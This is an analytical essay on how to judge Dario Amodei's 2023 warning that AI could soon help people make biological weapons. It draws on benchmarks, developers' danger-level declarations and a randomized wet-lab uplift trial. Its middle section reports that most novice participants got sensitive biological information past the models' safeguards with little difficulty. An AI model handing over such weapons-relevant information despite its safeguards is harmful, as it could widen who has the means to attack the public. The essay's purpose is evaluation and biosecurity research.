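# Scoring AI catastrophe warnings when the capability arrives and the harm does not

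## The question, and how to establish what a warning claimed

A warning is a public statement that a harm may happen, made at least partly to get someone to prevent it. Many warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) predict that AI systems will gain a dangerous ability and that people will then use it to do great damage. Researchers and executives have given such warnings for years (OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 text generator in 2019 because it feared misuse), and some of the dates they named have now passed. These warnings are awkward to score because AI systems can gain the ability without the damage following.

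On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, warned a US Senate subcommittee that in two to three years AI systems might be able to supply the scarce knowledge people need to make biological weapons (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, 2023). The third year ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic and other developers had said that some of their models had reached, or might have reached, related danger levels. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that seven weeks before the period ended, the heads of those companies were warning Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to design and create. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News in *Anthropic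 says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. But nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to help from an AI system.

It is hard to say whether Amodei was right, partly because "right" can mean several things. Capability arrival is the point at which an AI system can do the dangerous thing the warning described, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Realized harm is damage that has actually happened. Safeguards stand between the two and make misuse harder. They include a model's refusals, monitoring of users, limits on access, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Whether a safeguard made a difference is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if only that safeguard had been missing.

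Accuracy and influence also earn separate credit. A person earns accuracy credit for describing the danger correctly, and influence credit for leading others to prevent harm that would otherwise have happened. Amodei could deserve either without the other. He might have described the danger accurately at a hearing that changed nothing, or exaggerated it in a way that pushed companies into useful precautions.

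Capability is hard to observe. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other tools they already have, such as a search engine. Developers cannot measure uplift on real weapons work, so they rely on proxy tests. These are imperfect substitutes, as a written exam is for a test of laboratory skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that many questions on the WMDP benchmark, a widely used multiple-choice proxy, resemble a science quiz more than real-world work.

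### Four possible outcomes

At the same hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar raised a more everyday danger. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, records her example of a fraudster who uses AI to copy a granddaughter's voice and phones the grandmother for money. Suppose someone had warned that AI would soon copy voices well enough to fool relatives, and that people would lose their savings. The capability and the harm could each occur or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

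| | Harm occurs | Harm does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability arrives** | Software copies the granddaughter's voice, and the grandmother sends the money. | Software copies the voice, but the bank phones the real granddaughter before it releases the money. |
| **Capability does not arrive** | The software sounds like a robot. A fraudster with a bad phone line and a good story gets the money anyway. | The software sounds like a robot, and the grandmother hangs up. |

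When the capability and the harm both arrive, the warning looks good and few people argue. If the harm arrives without the capability, anyone who counts only damage can wrongly credit the warning. The grandmother has lost her savings, but the person who blamed AI was wrong about the cause. Similarly, if a trained microbiologist released a pathogen with no help from a chatbot, the attack would not vindicate Amodei, even though it would look as if it did.

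Even when neither the capability nor the harm arrives, a warning can be hard to score. Amodei wrote that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". If Congress had taken that advice and the capability had failed to appear, a critic could have called the warning false when it had worked. Writers on forecasting call a warning self-defeating when it causes the action that makes its own prediction false.

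In Amodei's case, the capability seems to have arrived, but the harm hasn't. Several explanations fit this outcome equally well. Safeguards may have stopped people who would otherwise have attacked. Perhaps nobody capable of using AI's help wanted to use it, or the remaining physical work was too hard, or three years was too short for a plot to mature. Before anyone can choose among these explanations, they need to establish what Amodei claimed.

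### Taking the written warning apart

The document to score is the prepared statement Amodei submitted for the hearing, which the Senate printed in full in its record. It is the earliest full text in which he committed to the claim and gave reasons and a date. He wasn't the first to raise the concern. He pointed the senators to testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, had given in March 2023, and The Washington Times (2023) noted that Anthropic had brought the same threat to the UN Security Council earlier in July. That history matters for tracing who influenced whom, but the statement is the record of what Amodei himself claimed.

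Its section on biology begins with a six-month study that Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and the researchers asked whether AI systems could fill in those steps. The systems of 2023 could fill in some, "incompletely and unreliably". The forecast comes next. One sentence gives a capability, a condition, a date and a probability, and the following sentence gives the harm.

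**Capability.** Amodei wrote of AI systems able to "fill in all the missing pieces". The 2023 models already filled in some pieces. Because he wrote "all", a later model that fills in more of them meets the description only if no hard-to-find pieces are left.

The feared harm is a large-scale biological attack, but Amodei forecast only that the new systems could "greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" to carry one out. He did not predict that an attack would happen, and he gave no number of attackers and no year. Elsewhere in the statement he used stronger language, writing of "extraordinarily grave threats to US national security" over the next two to three years and of AI that people could misuse "to cause large-scale destruction", but these are also statements about what could happen. Three years without an attack are therefore weaker evidence against him than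 they first appear. The likelihood ratio measures how weak. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. If attacks would be rare even if Amodei was right, then three years without one are nearly as probable if he was right as if he was wrong, and the ratio is close to 1.

**Condition.** The forecast is conditional, applying only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Most guardrails stop users from getting at a model's knowledge but don't remove it. Strictly, then, refusals and monitoring can't prevent an AI system from "being able" to fill in the pieces. The sentence makes better sense if "able" refers to what a user can extract. Amodei's examples fit this reading, since he described training Claude to turn down harmful requests and building systems to catch users who broke the rules.

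If the claim is about models without guardrails, researchers can test it by removing the guardrails, even if every public model has them. Anthropic had already done roughly this. According to its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the day after the hearing, experts spent more than 150 hours probing a version of the model without the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools.

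**Date.** Counted from July 25, 2023, "2-3 years" means July 2025 to July 2026. That range applies to the AI systems' capabilities. Amodei's text sets no deadline for an attack, and someone who used a 2026 model to plan one might need much longer to carry it out.

**Probability.** Amodei called the outcome a "substantial risk" and gave no number. He said a "straightforward extrapolation" from current systems suggested this risk, so he was expressing confidence in the trend as much as in the outcome.

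In plainer words, the claim is roughly that there is a substantial but unquantified chance that, by July 2026, AI systems without adequate safeguards will be able to supply every hard-to-find step in making a biological weapon. The second part of the claim is that, if they can, many more people may have the technical means for a large attack.

### What the senators heard and what the papers printed

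Amodei gave the senators a short summary instead of reading his statement aloud, and told them the written version covered more. The summary changed the key sentence. According to the official transcript, he kept "substantial risk" and the two to three years but dropped the condition. He also spoke of AI "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", where the written version referred to people who might have the technical capability. A listener could fairly take the spoken version as a claim about what was going to happen.

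He changed the claim further when he answered questions. He told Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", and most readers would take "likely" as stronger than "substantial". Near the end he said that to focus minds he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and added that without restraints on what people can do with AI "we're going to have a really bad time". This brought back a condition, in looser form, and also shifted the dates. On this version the period runs through December 2026, so it hasn't quite ended as of October 2026.

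In his opening remarks, before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and he added that it might be less.

Anthropic's post the next day was closer to the written text, and in places more careful. Its researchers thought AI could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone and could make some new tasks possible, but they called both effects "likely small today". The company wrote that the risks, "if unmitigated", might become real in two to three years "rather than five or more".

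Reporters worked mostly from the hearing, and their coverage tended to lose the condition. Fox News quoted the spoken sentence in full, which included "substantial risk" but not the condition. The Washington Times opened with the claim that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons" and gave the hedged version only further down. Bloomberg News's *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) described a possibility that malign actors could use AI to make such weapons more easily, but gave no probability or year. *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis business newspaper IBJ, reported that Amodei feared AI-made bioweapons "in as little as two years" and that he "predicted" malicious actors could use AI to help develop them. It also included the remark about a bad time, but several paragraphs away from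 the prediction it qualifies.

| Version | What happens | How probable | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written testimony (Amodei) | AI can supply all the missing pieces; more people could have the technical means to attack | "substantial risk" | 2–3 years | No appropriate guardrails |
| Spoken opening (Senate Judiciary Committee) | The same, "enabling" many more people to carry out attacks | "substantial risk" | 2–3 years | None |
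| Answers to senators (Senate Judiciary Committee) | Biological risks "come" | "likely" | 2–3 years; also "2025, 2026", perhaps 2024 | Nothing in place to restrain AI use |
| Company post (Anthropic) | AI speeds up bad actors and makes new tasks possible | "may" | 2–3 years | "If unmitigated" |
| The Washington Times, first sentence | AI tools spread bioweapons to irresponsible people | "will" | "not-too-distant future" | None |
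| IBJ | Malicious people use AI to help develop bioweapons | "could" | 2 or 3 years | In a separate quotation |
| Bloomberg News | Malign people use AI to make bioweapons more easily | "possibility" | "medium term" | None |

The choice among these rows can settle the verdict before anyone looks at the evidence. Suppose that by July 2026 the best models, with their safeguards off, could supply every missing piece, that the safeguards kept nearly all users from getting those pieces, and that nobody attacked. Amodei then did well on the written version. He did less well on his spoken opening, because he told the senators that many more people would gain the means, and they didn't. The first sentence in The Washington Times would be false, while no outcome could make Bloomberg's version false.

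Suppose instead that the models of 2026 helped a great deal but left out one essential step, such as a laboratory skill that can only be learned through practice. This time the written version fails, since "all the missing pieces" means all of them. The IBJ version passes easily, because it requires only that AI "help", and AI could already help a little in 2023. So press summaries sometimes make a warning so mild that it could hardly fail, rather than making it more extreme.

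For accuracy credit, the written text is the fair one to use. Amodei composed it in advance and referred to it in his spoken remarks, and it is the only complete version. One reasonable objection is that the spoken opening was also his, on a more visible stage, and that the written text shouldn't excuse him for leaving out the condition there. This has some force, and the omission counts against how he communicated. But it doesn't show that he believed or claimed something different, particularly as he brought a condition back before the hearing closed. A study of influence credit has to start from the spoken and printed versions, errors included, because legislators and readers acted, if they acted, on the version that reached them.

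Transcripts can also contain errors. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a lightly edited transcript four days after the hearing and advised readers to check quotations against the video. In one place it has "philanthropic is concerned" where Amodei had named his company, Anthropic.

### Probability words

Nobody can tell from the phrase alone whether "substantial risk" means 15% or 60%. This ambiguity matters because the evidence indicates that neither readers nor writers agree on a number.

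In 1951 the CIA's estimators wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was one of them, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what probability the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 percent, which startled the official, who had taken it to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what each of them had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

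Publishing numerical definitions for probability words does not ensure that readers will interpret the words as defined. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por had volunteers read sentences from the panel's reports, which give terms such as "very likely" official numerical meanings. The numbers volunteers assigned to these terms differed from the official ones even when the definitions were available to them.

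A warning's Brier score depends on what probability the reader takes its words to mean. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose one reader understands "substantial risk" as 20% and another understands it as 70%. If the event doesn't happen, the warning scores 0.04 on the first reading and 0.49 on the second.

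| Reading of "substantial risk" | Score if the capability arrived | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| 70% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The same two words yield an excellent forecast or one much worse than a coin toss, depending on the reader. A friendly scorer who already knows the outcome can always pick the flattering row, and a hostile one can pick the other. (A Brier score for a single forecast says little about anyone's skill in any case. It becomes informative over dozens of them.)

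Amodei's "likely" suggests a probability above 50%, but it is unclear what was likely. He said that the *risks* were likely to come, and a risk is already a statement about chance, so he might have meant that a danger would probably exist or that harm would probably follow. It is safer to report the score under a range of readings, such as 20% to 70%, and to say that the testimony doesn't narrow it further. If the verdict changes within that range, the wording is too vague to support a numerical verdict, and a scorer shouldn't give one.

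### Conditions that nothing can violate

The written testimony's second weakness is that Amodei never defined which guardrails would count as "appropriate". If the word is read loosely, an attack would mean the guardrails were not appropriate, and no attack would mean that they were and that the condition for danger was never met. On that reading, the forecast should get no credit for accuracy, because no outcome could contradict it.

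The remedy is to settle what the condition meant from what the speaker said at the time, before looking at how things turned out. Amodei's statements support two readings. He described measures Anthropic had already taken, such as retraining the model and looking for users who broke its rules, and the company's post adds filters that detect dangerous biological content. If he meant those measures, some guardrails were in place on the day he spoke, and the condition concerned whether they would keep up. But he also told the senators that "private action is not enough", and he asked for security standards along the whole AI supply chain, compulsory safety tests before release, and public money for the science of testing. If "appropriate" means that package, company safeguards alone don't satisfy the condition, and his forecast of danger could apply in full to a world in which every leading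 developer filters its models. Finding little danger in that world would then be evidence against his forecast.

A related gap concerns who has to put the guardrails in place. Amodei wrote that he worried that "not every actor will behave responsibly", and that bad actors might steal a model or adapt one that its developer had released openly. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces), and its developer can't enforce safeguards on the copies. At the hearing, Amodei explained that a company running a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, cut a user off or alter the model, but can do none of these after an uncontrolled release. So even when one company is careful, a careless release can happen in the same month. If guardrails have to cover every capable model, a single capable open-weight model is enough to leave the gap he described.

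Neither clue is conclusive, so a scorer may have to give two verdicts, one for each reading. That is still much better than reinterpreting the condition as news comes in.

Only the conditions that the speaker stated at the time count when scoring a warning. Amodei's guardrails clause counts because it is in the statement he submitted that day. A defender can't excuse a miss by saying now that the forecast covered only people with no scientific training, or only a world where DNA suppliers had stopped screening their orders. Those conditions might have been sensible to state in 2023, but Amodei didn't state them. Critics also can't ignore the guardrails clause because it is inconvenient, or add a prediction of an attack because a newspaper's first sentence seemed to contain one.

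The rule can accept a condition from anywhere in what the speaker said or wrote on that occasion, including the requests for action. Anything narrower could be too strict, because people leave obvious things unsaid, and nearly every warning to a legislature implies "unless you do something". Amodei's spoken opening dropped the guardrails clause but went on to ask for compulsory testing, and a fair reader can see that he expected testing to change the outlook. Someone who announces disaster and asks for nothing should be scored as having made an unconditional forecast.

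New claims in later writing count as new warnings, dated from their own publication. In January 2026, Amodei published a long essay on AI risk, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he was free to be more exact than he was before the Senate. Nothing new in the essay changes how the July 2023 forecast is scored.

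## Judging whether the capability arrived

Amodei's written forecast was about AI systems that could supply every hard-to-find step in making a biological weapon. Anyone scoring it has to decide what would show that such systems exist. People who say "the capability arrived" usually mean that an AI model passed a proxy test, that its developer declared it had reached a danger level, or that ordinary people did measurably better at the real work with its help.

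An AI system can do well on a test without helping people do the task better. An app that teaches first aid, for example, could get full marks on a first-aid exam, and its maker could announce that it was ready for emergencies, even though its users bandaged wounds no better than people who had watched a video. An admirer could cite the exam and a critic could cite the bandaging, and both would be telling the truth. Something close to this has happened with AI and biology.

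### Proxy tests

The best-known proxy test for this danger is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Its questions describe problems in virology experiments, often with an image, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do about it. According to Ho and Berg's (2025) analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the developers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

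The low score partly reflects the format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions that list 4 to 10 statements and require the test-taker to identify all the correct ones. Guessing true or false at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024, so the virologists' 22% is far above chance. They also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

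In the test developers' first results, published in April 2025, the leading model was OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own fields. Scores have risen since. In May 2026, the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

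Less than two years after Amodei testified, a model was beating most specialists at troubleshooting, a skill that textbooks teach badly. That supports his claim about the trend. But the model scored only 61%, and he wrote of "all the missing pieces".

Scores from different reports are also hard to compare. The Hindustan Times counted 322 questions in the VCT, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, counts 279. The developer used only the 107 that need no images, on which experts scored 21.1%. The developer says the VCT measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

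Zhang and colleagues also studied how 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments performed with the models. Participants worked on difficult problems from eight tests, all of which they could do at a computer. Some had only the internet, while others also had leading models from 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores.

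Novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), just above the experts' 22%, but this doesn't prove that AI turns beginners into virologists. Only ten novices took the written and multiple-choice tests, including the VCT, and they alternated between working with AI and working without it. The time limit may also have lowered the experts' score.

The models often did better alone than with a novice in charge, so the novices left some of the available help unused. 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This suggests that the guardrails of 2025 didn't much affect these scores, which matters for a forecast about AI without adequate guardrails.

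Zhang and colleagues measured people, but their study still belongs with the proxy tests because the participants answered questions and wrote code and did not have to make anything work in a laboratory.

Ho and Berg's criticism applies to nearly all such evidence. In June 2025 they reviewed the biological tests that eight AI developers had published, and concluded that a low score is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the models that could help an amateur would pass a test, and that 60% of the models that couldn't help would also pass. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, about 1.6, so it only slightly favours the view that the model is dangerous. A fail has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, about 0.13, which is fairly strong evidence that the model isn't dangerous.

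Models can pass without being useful to an attacker because the tests leave so much out. Written questions can't measure physical skill at the bench, and they are weak evidence of whether someone could get hold of a working laboratory without attracting attention. Some questions are also artificial. In one part of LAB-Bench, another common set of biology tests, models have to spot errors that the test's developers inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could just read the correct version.

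They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but made it plausible enough to justify precautions. They also conceded that requiring proof from realistic laboratory work for each new model might be too much to ask. Brent and McKelvey worry about underestimating the risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), they argue that assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier and on inadequate benchmarks.

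The choice of test can also change the answer. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, presents 20 tasks built from real records of drug discovery and genomics work. (LabBench is a different test from LAB-Bench.) The AI sees what a laboratory knew at a given point and has to choose the next experiment. The company then grades its choice on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria, based on what the laboratory decided. The best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

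The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the relevant knowledge. A novice usually wouldn't know which hint to give. The test has weaknesses, since each model attempted each task only once and a different laboratory might sensibly have made a different decision. Still, someone who had chosen this test instead of the VCT would probably say the capability hadn't fully arrived.

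Proxy tests support Amodei's warning if it is read as a claim that AI would come to know things that had been hard to find. They don't establish the warning on his own stricter wording.

### Declared danger levels

Developers can see evidence that outsiders can't, because they can run a model with its safeguards off and don't publish all the results. Several have defined danger levels in advance and promised stronger protections for models that reach them. Their announcements are seldom definite enough for a scorer to look up the date on which a model reached the relevant level.

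Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The level was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The activation shows that Anthropic couldn't rule out the capability, so it shouldn't be counted as confirmation that Opus 4 had it.

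Anthropic had some evidence of danger. In its trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. It is hard to say how worrying this was. According to Ho and Berg, Anthropic associated "significant additional risk" with a fivefold improvement over a baseline of 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, and Anthropic hadn't explained whether scores could go above 100%.

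OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and was acting as a precaution. Google also tightened its precautions that year. According to the Hindustan Times, all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would give such help to people with little scientific background.

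Anthropic's language became more definite in 2026, when its system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) used two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons that already exist and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and the rare expertise needed to create them. An unofficial summary, *CB Threat Models*, lists CB-1 as "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June, according to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2. A summary on the trading site Webull described Anthropic's position in August less definitely, saying the company was "acting as though" its models had crossed CB-1.

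| Date | System | Level | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Could not clearly rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High | Treated as reached, without definitive evidence |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 | Likely crossed (*CB Threat Models*) |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 and CB-2 | Met CB-1, not CB-2 (gentic.news) |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models generally | CB-1 | "Acting as though" crossed (Webull) |

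The rows about people with modest training are the relevant ones for Amodei's warning, because he forecast that a wider range of people would have the technical means to attack. CB-2 is mostly about what well-resourced experts could do. A model could fulfill his forecast without reaching CB-2, and a model that reached CB-2 by helping a few leading scientists wouldn't necessarily widen that range much.

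Stronger protections don't show that a model has reached a capability level, either. Anthropic added protections for both CB levels to Mythos 5, even though it had concluded that the model met only the lower one. Someone who dates a capability's arrival from the day a company switched on its safeguards would therefore get the date wrong, usually by placing it too early.

The definitions can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an August 2026 update to the company's threshold for novel weapons. The old wording concerned models that could "significantly help". A model now has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might give significant uplift but said they didn't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified,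 but "below the threshold" meant something different in September than in July, so a scorer needs to record which version applied on the day of each announcement.

A statement from September 2026 could cause a similar mix-up, because it concerns different users from the ASL-3 decision. Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, "were well below the threshold where they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user", as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). ASL-3 was about people with basic training. Skilled users need much more from a model before it helps them, so the statement doesn't show that the ASL-3 decision was a false alarm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that newer models can handle far more complex scientific tasks. Anthropic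 said it could no longer give the same assurance about them.

Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or to underreport danger, because a finding of danger creates extra work and delay. But Anthropic also has an incentive to report danger, because doing so lets it say that its chief executive's warning came true and advertises how capable its models are. Nothing suggests that Anthropic invented its findings, but a scorer should treat them as testimony from an interested party.

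Outside checks are of limited help. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 and pointed out that the decision relied heavily on labour-intensive tests. Outsiders would struggle to repeat those tests.

If it is enough for the developer to say that it could not rule the capability out, the capability arrived in May 2025, slightly before Amodei's period of two to three years. If the developer has to say that a model reached the level, the capability probably arrived between April and June 2026, just inside that period, although the accounts of Anthropic's exact wording are second-hand and don't quite agree. In both cases the levels require only significant help, which is less than Amodei described.

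### What people could do in a laboratory

The most direct evidence comes from a randomized controlled trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 153 novices work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests.

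Participants worked alone on five tasks that were chosen to represent, together, making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

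Four of the 77 people with AI did so, or 5.2%. In the internet-only group it was five of 76, or 6.6%.

AI didn't help on the main measure, where the group without it finished one person ahead. The other results look somewhat better for AI. Its users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. On one core task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. AI users were also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

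After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a cut of about a quarter) to 2.62. They also estimated a probability of about 85% that AI gives some benefit. These estimates deserve less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the method after the trial. But the analysis is reasonable, and it suggests that a very large benefit was unlikely.

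Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with only nine successes in total would have had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

The nine successes allow a rough estimate of how much the trial should change someone's mind. If AI made no difference, each successful person was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group is about 25%. If AI doubled the odds of success, about two in three successes should come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four falls to about 10%. The likelihood ratio for doubling against no effect is therefore about 0.4. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end up at roughly 30% for doubling, which is a meaningful drop but far from ruling it out. For a tripling, the ratio is about 0.16, so the trial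 is much stronger evidence against a tripling than against a doubling.

The result still surprised people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 77 people, conducted before the results were known. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median forecast was 27% success with AI and 12% without it.

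| | Internet only | With AI | With AI ÷ internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Part of this error had nothing to do with AI. Forecasters underestimated how hard the tasks were, predicting that novices with only the internet would do nearly twice as well as they did. The virologists' percentages were clearly the least accurate, as Parry and colleagues found, but they expected the smallest relative benefit from AI. That makes their row the closest of the three on the question that matters most for Amodei's warning. I wouldn't read much into this, since only 17 virologists took part and a ratio of two medians is a crude measure.

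The trial is most useful as a check on the proxy tests. Participants could use o3, which had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the VCT a few months earlier. So a model can do extremely well on that test without making novices measurably better at laboratory work. A higher test score in 2026 therefore can't establish practical uplift without other evidence.

The trial can't show how much the models of 2026 help. It ended on August 22, 2025, four weeks into the final year of Amodei's period, and developers released much stronger models over the next eleven months. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and this may have made the tasks too easy. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, and the participants had only four hours of training in how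 to use AI. The trial also excluded people with some scientific training, who could also widen the range of possible attackers.

Whether the result will last depends partly on why the novices failed. One explanation is that laboratory work takes hands-on skill, which better chatbots might not supply. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

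Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, investigated this by reading participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. The analysis, by SecureBio and RAND, focuses on a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have got this step right, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

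Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so future trials might find more uplift. That seems plausible, but better answers to questions are proxy-test evidence, and Zhang and colleagues' novices failed to get the best out of their models even when the answers were available.

A repeat of the trial with newer models would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one as of early November 2026. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected a 2026 repeat to find a median success rate of 7% with AI, rising to 11% in 2030. They had predicted far too much success in the first trial and may have overcorrected.

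Amodei's warning is unproven on the practical evidence. The one large trial found no clear benefit at the start of the final year his warning covered, and there is no comparable result from the end of that year.

### Choosing the evidence before the answer

As with the guardrails condition, a scorer should decide which kind of evidence will count before looking at the result. Otherwise Amodei's supporters can cite the VCT and his critics can cite the trial.

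"We will see whether AI helps novices" is too loose a description of the evidence, because it would let someone switch from the 5.2% to the estimate of 1.4 after seeing both. A scorer waiting for a repeat of the trial could commit to using the share of novices who complete all the core tasks, and say in advance how large a difference would count as arrival. By a standard calculation, the new trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. With 77 in each, another null result would be likely even if AI had doubled the success rate.

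The scorer should then report separate verdicts for test results, developers' declarations and practical performance, because averaging them would hide the disagreement that readers most need to see. A legislator deciding whether to fund better safety tests might reasonably act on the first two, while a historian asking whether AI had actually made weapons accessible to more people would want the third. For the models of 2026, the verdict on practical performance is still "unknown", and a scorer shouldn't substitute a test score or a company's announcement for it.

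## Judging whether the harm occurred, and what its absence shows

A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, but scorers can count or ignore smaller and more unusual events to get the verdict they want. Writing down beforehand what kind of harm would count, how large it would have to be, what part AI must have played, and by when it had to happen helps prevent this.

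Amodei warned of a biological attack, meaning the deliberate release of a germ or toxin. A laboratory accident wouldn't count, even if a chatbot had advised the technician. He described the attack as large-scale but didn't give a number. Researchers who forecast such events often use a threshold of 100,000 deaths, but many people would call an attack that killed 500 large, so a scorer could sensibly report results for both thresholds.

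Most disputes would probably be about whether AI caused the attack. People now ask chatbots about all sorts of plans, so finding a chatbot on an attacker's phone proves little. For the attack to count, AI must have supplied something the attacker would otherwise have lacked. Amodei gave a date only for the capability, so anyone who scores him on attacks has to add a deadline and should say that they added it.

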